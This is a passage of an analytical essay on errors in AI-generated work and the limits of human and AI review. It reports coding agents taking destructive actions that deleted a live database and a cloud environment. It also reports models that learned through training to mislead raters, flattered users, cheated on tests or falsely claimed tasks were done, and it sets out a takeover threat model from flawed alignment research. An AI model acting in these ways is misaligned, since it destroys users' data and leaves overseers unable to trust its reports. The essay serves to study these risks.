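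The third reason is that the reviewer may share the assumptions behind the work. The software teacher Alexey Grigorev described an example in early 2026. He was using a coding agent to set up a website with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers according to a file listing what exists. The agent had created some duplicates, and it proposed removing everything in the file. The plan relied on a wrong assumption about the file, which Grigorev shared, so it seemed sensible when he reviewed it and he let the agent go ahead. The file he had supplied was an old one that described his live teaching site. The command deleted the site's database, with years of students' work, and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff recovered the data a day later from a copy that Grigorev could not see.

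Finally, people still explain anomalies away. In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a White House commission's report on children's health cited at least seven studies that did not exist. Some links in the report contained a marker typical of OpenAI's tools, though the government did not confirm that anyone had used AI. The president's press secretary blamed "formatting issues". The health department said the substance of the report was unaffected, and an Australian department said the same of another report a few months later. That may be true of both reports, but a made-up reference shows that nobody looked up the source, so readers have little reason to assume that anyone checked the rest.

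These are single incidents, so they cannot show how often AI-generated work contains such errors or whether people would have made fewer. Only the reports had been through anything like a formal review.

### Twenty-five minutes for each change

Suppose a team has eight engineers who can each spend five hours a week reviewing changes to its software, for a total of 2,400 minutes. If the team produces 32 changes a week, each change gets 75 minutes of review. If AI tools triple the number of changes to 96, each gets 25 minutes.

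The number of errors that get past review is the number of changes, times the errors per change, times the share of errors that reviewers miss. AI may reduce the errors per change, but reviewers have less time, so they miss a larger share. Suppose engineers used to make one error in every four changes, and every 25 minutes of review finds half of the remaining errors. Reviewers then miss one error in eight when they have 75 minutes, but half when they have 25.

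| | Changes | Errors made | Share missed | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 32 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Three times the changes, same error rate | 96 | 24 | 1/2 | 12 |
| Three times the changes, a third of the error rate | 96 | 8 | 1/2 | 4 |
| Three times the changes, a twelfth of the error rate | 96 | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |

In this example, AI would have to make fewer than a twelfth as many errors per change to improve on the old result. If it made a third as many per change, the total number of errors would stay the same, but four times as many would get through review.

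The figure of one twelfth depends on how quickly we assume reviewers find errors. If, in the first 25 minutes, they find nearly every error they will ever find, a reduction to a third is enough. Most teams could measure this by planting errors and recording when reviewers find them.

The team could also spend 75 minutes on each of the 16 most dangerous changes, which would leave 15 minutes for each of the other 80. At the original error rate, the total number of errors that get through would rise from 12 to nearly 14 a week, but the number in the dangerous changes would fall from two a week to one every two weeks. This is probably a good trade if the team can tell which changes are dangerous, but AECL, the Mars project and Boeing all misjudged that.

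A low error rate can make reviewers miss a larger share of the errors. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target, a task similar to screening luggage. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Reading code is a different task, but an engineer who has approved 50 good changes in a row probably reads the next one less carefully.

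Science shows signs of the same pressure. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. *AI in Science: Early Insights* concludes that the bottleneck in research is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking. These figures reflect the scientists' own impressions, and a backlog of hypotheses is dangerous only if people rely on them before they are tested.

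### What Amazon said about its outages

Two sets of outages at Amazon have become the standard examples of AI-generated work going wrong at a large company, but Amazon disputes both.

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that an Amazon coding agent called Kiro had caused a 13-hour interruption at the company's cloud business in December 2025. According to employees, engineers had let Kiro make changes to a system that customers used, and it chose to delete and recreate the system's environment. The employees said the agent had the same permissions as the engineers, who had not needed a second person's approval.

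Amazon replied that the cause was human error. It said an engineer had broader permissions than intended, and the same thing could have happened with any other tool or a manual command. It also said the interruption affected only a cost-tracking service in one region of China. Amazon nevertheless introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

The second dispute began after Amazon's shopping site failed for about six hours on 5 March. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note for a meeting of the company's engineers. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the contributing factors, and said that good practices and safeguards for some new uses of AI were not yet fully established. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to approve their AI-assisted changes.

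Amazon then published a correction saying that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved AI tools and that none had involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also denied introducing the new approval rule and described the meeting as a routine review of operations.

Amazon is in the best position to know what happened, but it sells Kiro and so has a strong interest in how customers see the product. Its employees also had direct knowledge, but the public cannot judge how much each of them saw. If the correction is accurate, the March outages are poor evidence that AI-written code is unreliable, and a single incident hardly supports the "trend" described in the note.

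But Amazon's explanations do not really separate human error from AI error. In the wiki case, an AI tool gave bad advice and a person acted on it without checking, which is how errors in AI-generated work get past review. In the December case, Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the environment. That is a reason to have a barrier that stops anyone from deleting it, so the peer review rule was a sensible response whoever was to blame.

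### Two failures without AI

In November 2026 a series of failures hit American institutions within six days, and many people suspected AI.

| Date | What failed | The organisation's explanation | Alleged role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft 365 | A latent defect from a July update | None established |
| 13 November | The FAA's communications network | A router installation that flooded the network with messages | None established |
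| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's banking services | A software bug in one of its own hardware systems | Rushed patches for flaws found by AI |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's classified network | Scheduled routine maintenance | Rushed patches for flaws found by AI |

The Microsoft outage cut off most users of Exchange Online, the company's email service for organisations, from their mailboxes. It lasted just under 24 hours, according to the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Microsoft attributed the outage to a defect in a Windows configuration on Exchange Online's gateway servers, which receive users' traffic (*Post Incident Report*, 2026).

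A July update introduced the defect. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, uses the preliminary report to explain why testing missed it. Under heavy load, tasks inside a Windows process competed for the same resource until they used up the server's processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines, whose processors have more cores, but the load tests had focused on weaker machines. The update passed the tests and ran worldwide without trouble for more than three months.

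On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams meeting service had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says its service would normally have coped with this combination. But when a server stopped responding, its traffic moved automatically to another server with the same defect.

Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of use, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more traffic. If half the servers fail, the load on the rest doubles. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Spare servers protect well against one broken machine, but here they spread the failure because they all ran the same faulty code.

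Going back to the previous version, the usual emergency measure, did not work quickly either, because Microsoft had designed it for recent changes and this change was months old. The July update shows a limit of staged releases, which Microsoft also uses. A small first group of machines can reveal an error only if those machines meet the conditions that trigger it.

The air traffic failure began at about 3:30 p.m. the next day, when data and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control aircraft between airports, according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. The government stopped departures across the country until 8:15 p.m. It did so "out of an abundance of caution", according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Silverman (2026), in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop*, reports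 about 12,500 cancelled flights, though the ground stop did not cause all of them.

A contractor, L3Harris, had been replacing a copper connection with optical fibre in El Dorado, Arkansas. The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress that technicians first tried to install a new router on 21 October and failed. Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026) quotes him saying that on 13 November a technician "ultimately forced it through". The technician did not know that the fibre line was faulty. The installation flooded the backup copper line with messages, and these spread through the network.

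L3Harris (2026) instead blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which years of testing had not revealed and which the change from copper to fibre made worse. Both accounts could be true, since a bad line could have triggered a latent incompatibility, but they lead to different remedies. Bedford's account suggests stopping an installation that is going wrong, while L3Harris has asked the manufacturer to change the router's software.

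All four recurring reasons seem to have played a part. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that officials had allowed daytime work at remote sites because they considered the risk low, and that crews had done similar work thousands of times without incident. The failed attempt in October was a warning. Roda points out in *When nobody checks the work* that the FAA's backup communications ran on the same network as its primary ones, so a single fault could disable both.

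According to Roda, nobody has linked either failure to AI. The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic three days before the ground stop, but officials did not connect it with the outage. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved in its failure. Both failures therefore belong with the older precedents. They also show why it is risky to assume that AI caused an error just because it was in use nearby.

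### Rushed patches for flaws found by AI

The bank and NSA failures are harder to classify. JPMorgan's spokesman attributed Monday's trouble to a software bug, called it "a Chase-only issue" and said it affected other banks only when they were party to a transaction with Chase (Bussewitz and Sweet, 2026, *A technical issue at JPMorgan Chase triggers online banking delays*). An NSA statement described "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance" (quoted in Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). Marco Rubio, the Secretary of State and national security adviser, said that the week's failures had different causes and that there was no evidence of an attack.

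Others blamed AI indirectly. AI models have become very good at finding security flaws, and organisations hurry to patch them before attackers with similar models can exploit them. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini (2026), in *A failure of implementation*, that botched patches of this kind were linked to both the NSA outage and the banking outages. The Washington Sun, citing three people familiar with private talks, reported that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays that report but notes that Stanciuc's publication had not verified it.

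The explanations are compatible, because installing patches is a large part of routine maintenance and a patch can contain a bug. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Classified NSA communications network down, people familiar say*, also reported that the outage might be linked to a series of software upgrades. The claim is plausible, but the public record does not yet establish it. Neither JPMorgan's statement nor the NSA's mentions flaws found by AI, and the claim rests on a senator's office and anonymous sources. Even the list of affected banks is uncertain. Forlini names Bank of America and Wells Fargo alongside JPMorgan, but Bussewitz and Sweet had reported that Bank of America's own services were working normally on the Monday.

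The growth in patches is better documented. Stanciuc cites a Wall Street Journal count that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 security flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. The November update fixed nearly 1,100, according to *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (Goldstein, 2026). If an organisation had to test each October fix separately with the same staff, it would have about an eighth as much time for each as a year earlier. Bank of America added 1,000 contractors to the 3,000 of its own staff working on patches, which increases capacity by only a third. In practice, staff test the many fixes in an update together, so their workload has grown less than the number of fixes.

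Experts disagree about whether anyone made an avoidable mistake. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that this was a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agreed that staff often lack the time to test every update fully, but he sees the disruption as a necessary phase. He said that closing a cracked bridge for repairs is inconvenient, but a collapse would be worse. He expects fewer patches once organisations have dealt with the underlying flaws.

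Steinhauer's argument is strongest for flaws that attackers already know about. Goldstein, a former Pentagon official and chief information officer of Chicago, recalls that his teams used to wait to see whether patches broke anything for other people before installing them. He thinks organisations can no longer wait like this. In October the NSA told organisations to correct flaws in PHP, the software behind most websites, immediately or take their systems offline. In such cases, even a week's delay may be more dangerous than a poorly tested patch. If an organisation finds a flaw in its own internal software that outsiders probably don't know about, a few more days of testing would often be worth the risk.

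If Warner's office is right, AI found the flaws, but people may have written the faulty patches, and people decided how fast to install them. The episode would then be evidence that AI can overload the people who check changes even when it writes none of those changes.

### Training that rewards unnoticed errors

The Therac-25's faults were hard to find because they depended on timing. Nobody designed them to be hard to find, and the development process didn't select for faults that were. AI-generated work can differ in this respect because of how developers train the models.

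In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. This usually improves the model. But when a rater overlooks an error, training rewards the error along with the rest of the answer.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct, 100 contain an obvious error and 100 contain a subtle one. Raters notice 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, so they approve the 800 correct answers, 10 with obvious errors and 90 with subtle errors. If training makes the model produce answers in those proportions, and equally skilled reviewers then check its work, the result is:

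| Per 1,000 answers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 800 | 889 |
| Obvious errors | 100 | 11 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers find | 100 | 20 |
| Errors that reviewers miss | 100 | 91 |

The trained model makes 111 errors instead of 200, but the reviewers now find only 18% of them instead of half, although they are exactly as careful as before. Their records would show an 80% drop in the errors they found, but the number of errors reaching users would have fallen by only 9%. A manager who saw those records might well decide to cut the time for review.

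Ordinary testing has a milder version of this effect, since the errors left after a test are the ones it cannot detect. It is milder because testing does not make the programmer more likely to make undetectable errors next time, whereas training changes the model and can make such errors more likely.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) suggests that a model can also learn to be convincing, which the example does not account for. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on feedback of this kind, using questions about long texts and programming problems, and gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer. Training made the models better at persuading people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24% on the reading questions and 18% on the programming problems. Some of the trained model's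 programs were wrong but passed the tests that evaluators had written, and they were also harder to read. The size of the effect may not carry over, because the models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, though 25 minutes is also a short time to review a large change to a complex system.

A real product had a similar problem in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations and in a trial with users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and trusted the positive results. It began withdrawing the update three days after the release.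 The trial could not serve as an independent check because both it and part of the training measured whether users liked the model.

Developers can reward models for passing automatic tests instead of for winning human approval. That works well where the tests cover everything that matters, as they nearly do in some mathematics. Elsewhere it favours errors that the tests do not cover, so reviewers have to look for a different set of errors, which may be easier or harder to see. Goldstein warns company boards that an AI agent "is built to please" and will skip an important step to deliver the answer they asked for. He offers no evidence that this happened in any of the November failures, but his warning is a fair description of what such training can encourage.

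### Whether these are still honest errors

The label "honest error" fits the simplest cases. Nobody at Deloitte seems to have wanted false references in the report, and Grigorev did not want to delete his own site. Using an AI system without checking its work may still be negligent, particularly for a firm that charges hundreds of thousands of dollars and does not at first disclose that it used one.

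Errors that training has favoured are harder to classify. The raters did not intend to reward them, and the developers did not intend to produce them. The model may not represent the answer as false, and if so, it is not deceiving anyone in the sense that scheming requires. But unlike honest errors made through carelessness, these errors are not a random sample of mistakes. Under Shah and colleagues' broad definition of knowing, some of them might not count as mistakes.

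Selective publication is the closest of the older parallels to AI training. In both cases, the misleading results come from selection, so investigating individuals for bad intent will not reveal the problem. The main difference is speed, since scientists may take years to learn which papers journals tend to accept, while a developer can run a round of training in days and apply the result to every copy of the model.

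An AI developer also has an advantage that science lacked, because it can keep every answer and rating, including the answers that raters rejected. It could give experts several days to examine a random sample of approved answers, then estimate how many errors its raters had missed and of what kind. If it found many and kept training on the same ratings without telling its customers, it would be hard to describe the resulting errors as honest mistakes.

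## AI as a checker of technical work

AI can both produce and check technical work. In Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reviewed psychology papers for about 30 cents each and found 71 of 100 planted errors. In the older failures, people often skipped checks for lack of time or money, so the availability of cheap AI checks weakens the comparison.

An organisation that can afford to check everything also depends less on judging correctly which parts need checking. AECL, the Mars project and Boeing each decided that the faulty part was not critical, so they did not give it their strictest checks. In November 2026 OpenAI searched Linux, an operating system that runs on most servers, for flaws that let someone with limited access take control of a machine. One automated run confirmed 948 of them and wrote patches, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270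 per flaw, according to OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, though someone still has to decide whether to install the patches.

### Two old flaws in PHP

The programming language PHP runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that, in the first flaw, a request that reached PHP's memory limit at a particular moment could make PHP leave some internal data half prepared and later treat it as valid. Like the Therac-25 fault in Tyler, this flaw depended on timing, so ordinary tests were unlikely to reveal it.

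People had come close to finding the flaw several times. Calif's *php2shell*, an account by the security firm that eventually demonstrated an attack, begins with a related flaw that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004. In 2020 a user reported that PHP could run out of memory and fail to delete temporary files, but nobody treated the report as important. Four years later another firm, Quarkslab, spent two months auditing PHP. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) says that the budget covered only the most critical code.

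While fixing one of Quarkslab's findings, a PHP developer noticed the first signs of the memory problem. Nobody could show how an attacker would use it, and every proposed fix had drawbacks. The security team worked by consensus and could not agree on a fix, so work stalled repeatedly. The PHP Foundation calls the delay a structural failure.

Human reviewers had therefore seen the problem but not how dangerous it was. Calif began its own audit on 30 July 2026, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and reported a working attack within two weeks. OpenAI reported the same underlying problem on the same day as Calif, and Google's security firm Wiz followed later in August. The foundation made fixing the problem its top priority. Similarly, once the physicist in Tyler learned to reproduce Malfunction 54 at will, AECL could no longer explain it away.

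The discovery also depended on human knowledge. According to Calif, other teams had already run extensive AI-assisted audits of PHP. Calif's own audit succeeded after a few days of asking questions based on Esser's earlier work. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the firm's warning that "No model is simply capable of unearthing 'all bugs' with simple prompts."

OpenAI presented the episode as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. But Amazon detected some attacks before the public announcement, as Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet*. Those attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

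AI-assisted research has also brought PHP's security team many more reports. Between 1 July and mid-October, the team published 15 confirmed vulnerabilities and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. The foundation does not say what share of the reports came from AI. A person still decides on every report, so easier searching can mean more work for the people who evaluate the results.

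### Errors planted in research papers

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues built a checker from GPT-5 for *To Err Is Human* (2025) and ran it on 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. The checker looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, and flagged an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 of these flags themselves and confirmed 263. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, but they thought 86 might affect a paper's results or mislead its readers.

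The researchers planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers to measure how many the checker would miss, since confirming the errors it flagged could not show this. The checker found 60% of the planted errors.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers that were too recent for the models to have seen in training. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant and included faulty equations, inconsistent numbers and misquoted sources. Twelve AI systems, including the researchers' own, Skepthical, reviewed these papers along with clean copies, which were used to measure how often the systems raised false alarms. Litvak made the task harder by deleting information from some papers as well as inserting mistakes.

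| Study | Errors planted | Share found by the best system | Flags that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90, in AI papers | 60% (only one tested) | 17% |
| Litvak | 100, in psychology papers | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177, in astrophysics papers | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180, in machine learning papers | 81% | 13% |

The *BMJ*'s reviewers found only about three of nine planted errors. The rates are not directly comparable because the papers and errors were different, but a current model is probably better than a typical reviewer at finding this kind of mistake. The models in these studies are also older than the best now available.

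A system's performance depends heavily on its instructions. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, found 29% of the errors in the astrophysics papers when Zubeldia and colleagues gave it a one-sentence request for a referee report. With detailed instructions, the same agent and model found 61%. The agent could run code in both cases, but with the short request it wrote no scripts to check calculations. An author who says only that an AI reviewed a paper therefore tells readers very little about how well it was checked.

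False alarms were rare overall but common among mathematical objections. In the same study, the leading systems' mathematical objections to clean papers were false 30% of the time in astrophysics and 67% of the time in machine learning. Even a low rate of false alarms can leave many comments to read. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers. Some of the comments that matched no planted error may have identified real problems in the original papers, but nobody checked.

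Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Litvak points out that nobody knows how often each kind of error occurs in real papers, so a system that finds 71% of planted errors could find a very different share of natural errors.

### The five older failures

A current AI system could plausibly have found several of the historical errors if given the right documents. This is an estimate, since the studies above did not test these cases.

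| Case | Documents the system would need | Could it have found the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25 | The source code | Probably, since both faults are of well-known kinds |
| Mars Climate Orbiter | The interface specification and the code of SM_FORCES | Very probably |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | The published paper for a clue, and the spreadsheet for the cause | Almost certainly, for the formula |
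| MCAS | Boeing's designs, hazard assessments and simulator results | Only in part |
| Replication crisis | Unpublished results or new data | Seldom from a paper alone |

The Reinhart and Rogoff paper is the clearest case, because one of its tables contained averages that did not match the figures above them. An AI reviewer that recalculated every average would have found the discrepancy and could have asked for the spreadsheet. The missing postwar years would have been harder to notice, because the paper did not mention them.

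Skepthical checks units with a software tool, but a check that compares only the type of quantity would have missed the Mars error, because pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse. The system would have needed information about which unit the code had used, which the thruster file alone would not have shown. It could also have compared the file with the spacecraft's own figures.

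In the case of MCAS, an AI system with access to Boeing's files could have noticed that one of the company's simulator tests contradicted its assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. It could not have worked out from documents how quickly airline pilots would actually react. Boeing's engineers had already raised several of the right questions, so a warning from an AI system might have been dismissed too. An agent that could run the simulator with a faulty sensor would have been more useful, because it could have shown the aircraft diving.

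To test today's models fairly, researchers would have to plant similar faults in unfamiliar systems rather than use the original documents, because the models' training data includes accounts of these accidents.

### When different models make the same mistake

Different AI models' errors overlap, so using several models to check work doesn't provide fully independent checks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, while among human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

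If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts leaves (1 + 2r)/3 of the original error variance:

| Forecasters | Correlation r | Error variance left after averaging three |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 33% |
| People | 0.2 | 47% |
| AI models | 0.77 | 85% |

Averaging three AI models therefore removes only 15% of the variance.

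A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models answered a question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

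Better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among those that share a developer or underlying design. As models improve, they should make fewer mistakes, but those that remain could be harder for another model to catch.

Checking for errors doesn't require models to agree, as voting does, because one model noticing an error is enough if somebody follows it up. When Litvak pooled the findings of every system, the number of planted errors found rose from 71 to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. The commercial tool Refine.ink found only 57 by itself and cost about $50 per paper, so it would be a poor choice as the only reviewer. But it would be a good second reviewer, since it found more of the errors the best model had missed than any other system did.

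Even so, the 11 systems in Litvak's ranking tended to miss the same errors. If they had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing a given error would have been about 0.015%, so together they should have found all 100. Instead, all 11 missed the same seven, and in each case Litvak had deleted information from the paper. One deletion was the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, readers cannot tell whether the researchers left out results they did not like, one of the practices behind the replication crisis.

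A model's judgment of its own work is especially doubtful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that they preferred their own output to better human work. A company that lets a model choose between the model's draft and an employee's could therefore discard the better one. The studies of AI reviewers by Litvak and by Zubeldia's team risk a similar problem, because both used AI models to decide whether a reviewer had found a planted error. Zubeldia's team used models from three companies to reduce the risk, but had people check those decisions for only one paper.

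Training could also weaken an AI check. If developers reward a model for work that an AI reviewer approves, they will also reward the errors it misses, just as they do with human raters. They would need to keep at least one reviewer out of training and use it only for measurement.

Giving a reviewer a different source of information is often better than adding another model. The review system Skepthical has to open an author's cited papers and compare them with the author's claims. It found 47% of the citation errors in the astrophysics papers, while no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code could have fetched the same cited papers but never did. In machine learning, where the models seemed to know the literature well, opening the cited papers gave no clear advantage.

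### Checking a proof by computer

Formal verification goes further, because the program that checks a proof shares nothing with the AI model that wrote it. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), they found the proof on 18 October, and a version in Lean followed the next day. Lean is a programming language for mathematics that a computer can check. The process works like this:

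1. Somebody defines the relevant objects in Lean, such as a wave and a measure of its size. Most everyday concepts are already in a shared library.
2. Using those definitions, they write the exact statement to prove.
3. A person or an AI writes the proof. It can be thousands of lines long.
4. A small program called the kernel checks whether every step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. It rejects the proof if a single step fails.
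5. A reader asks Lean to list the assumptions behind the proof, which reveals any step that the author skipped.
6. The reader compares the formal statement and its definitions with the original problem.

The first five steps leave almost no room for a mistake in the reasoning. The kernel only applies rules, so a faulty argument cannot pass by being persuasive. The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for experts to examine closely, and other people can recheck the proof with a separately written kernel.

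Only the sixth step can reveal whether the statement means what its author intended. Much simplified, the local smoothing conjecture claims that a single number C limits how sharply any wave can focus, relative to how rough it was at the start. Two formal versions might look almost the same:

- There is a number C such that, for every starting wave, focusing ≤ C × roughness.
- For every starting wave, there is a number C such that focusing ≤ C × roughness.

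The first version is a strong claim because the same C has to work for every wave. In the second, C can be different for each wave, which makes the claim nearly empty. For a wave with a roughness of 2, C can be 5 if the focusing is 10, or 500 if the focusing is 1,000. Lean would accept a correct proof of either version. This mistake is invented, and many specialists would spot it in a famous conjecture, but they would have to read the statement to do so.

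In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 on a public list. The proof checker Lean verified the proof. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had published the problem in three places and left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle had proved the version without the condition, which was much easier and followed from a known result. The proof was correct, but the harder problem remained open. The proof did expose the omission, which nobody had noticed before.

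Security proofs have had a similar problem. In 2005 researchers proved that the exchange of messages that sets up a protected Wi-Fi connection had certain security properties. Vanhoef and Piessens (2017) showed in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* how an attacker could make a device reinstall an old encryption key and then read some of its traffic. The attack did not contradict the proof, because the mathematical model did not cover when a device should install the key and so the proof did not rule out installing it twice.

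### What AI can check almost completely

AI and formal tools can now check a proof almost completely once specialists agree on the formal statement. They can do the same for arithmetic, spreadsheet formulas and unit conversions if they have the original files and someone has recorded the units. They may also be able to do it for a program whose whole purpose fits in a short, exact specification. SM_FORCES nearly fits that description, since its main function was to convert thruster data into figures in a set format and unit.

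Searches for security flaws are less complete. A working attack proves that a flaw exists, so a maintainer can quickly confirm a good report. But a search that finds no attack does not prove that the software is safe, as the earlier audits of PHP showed.

People still have to judge what a specification should require and whether its assumptions about the world are true. Boeing could have formally proved that MCAS moved the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees whenever a single sensor read too high, because its engineers had designed it to do that. AI can point out an assumption or suggest an experiment, but it cannot learn from documents alone how a tired pilot will react or whether a drug that worked in mice will help patients. Somebody has to collect that evidence and decide how much is enough.

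## Whether such errors could cause an AI catastrophe

None of the five older failures threatened humanity, and no known error in AI-generated work has done so either. The argument that such an error could threaten humanity is about research meant to make very powerful AI systems safe. If developers got that research wrong without noticing, they might build a system that nobody could stop.

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, expects the likeliest route to disaster to run through slop, AI-generated work that looks sound at first glance and is not. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would by default kill or permanently disempower humanity. To prevent this, somebody would first have to solve hard problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend. His argument then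 needs five premises:

1. Developers will use earlier AI systems, roughly as capable as people, to solve these problems.
2. The solutions will be hard to verify.
3. Nobody can fully test a solution without building the superintelligence and running the risk.
4. The solutions will look sound and be wrong.
5. Developers will rely on them.

If all five hold, a developer builds the superintelligence believing it is safe, and people discover the mistake too late or never. Neither the developer nor the AI system that did the research has to intend harm.

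Someone who gives each of the five premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together a chance of about 33% (0.8⁵). At 95% each, the result is 77%, and at 50% it is 3%. Moderate disagreements about each premise can therefore lead to very different conclusions.

### The five premises and the precedents

Developers have already started to use AI for alignment research, so the first premise is probably true. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe. The FDA approved the Therac-25 in a similar way, by comparing it with machines already on the market. Small risks add up over such a chain. If each of ten steps independently had a 5% chance of containing an undetected serious error, the chance of at least one such error would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

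The precedents give the second premise only weak support. Anyone who compared the Mars thruster file with its specification could have confirmed the wrong unit, and anyone who opened Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet could easily have seen that the formula was wrong. These errors survived because nobody looked in the right place. Boeing's assumption about pilots' reactions is a closer parallel, because reading alone could not have settled it.

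*Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that much alignment research depends on judgements that people make badly and cannot easily check. For example, researchers can measure how honestly a model answers test questions, but must then judge what the result implies about a more powerful model. Physicists in the 19th century made a comparable mistake when most of them accepted that light travelled through a substance called the aether. They eventually abandoned the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905, and although they had been wrong for decades, the mistake endangered nobody.

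AI differs most from the older cases on the third premise. The physicist in Tyler could fire the Therac-25 without a patient on the table, and Boeing could have simulated a faulty sensor. AI developers can test weaker systems, or a powerful one in an artificial environment. But they need to know how the powerful system will behave once it has real power, and a capable system may detect that it is being tested. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing to make severe harm from AI mistakes very unlikely, as it has for human mistakes. That reasoning is much less reassuring for a system that developers can test realistically only by risking such harm.

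There is some evidence for the fourth premise, since training can favour errors that reviewers overlook. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that AI systems often oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger or harder tasks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* cites developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed a task in 29% of attempts. The rates on ordinary work are presumably lower. But a developer who asks an AI system to solve superintelligence alignment won't know whether the system can do it, so the results on impossible tasks may be more relevant.

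The precedents support the fifth premise best. AECL, the Mars project and Boeing all relied on faulty work under financial or time pressure, some of them after being warned. Wentworth adds that a company might want its safety team mainly for appearances, or that a large organisation might implement a simplified version of a good solution. But a collection of failures cannot show how likely organisations are to act this way.

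### When the first failure is final

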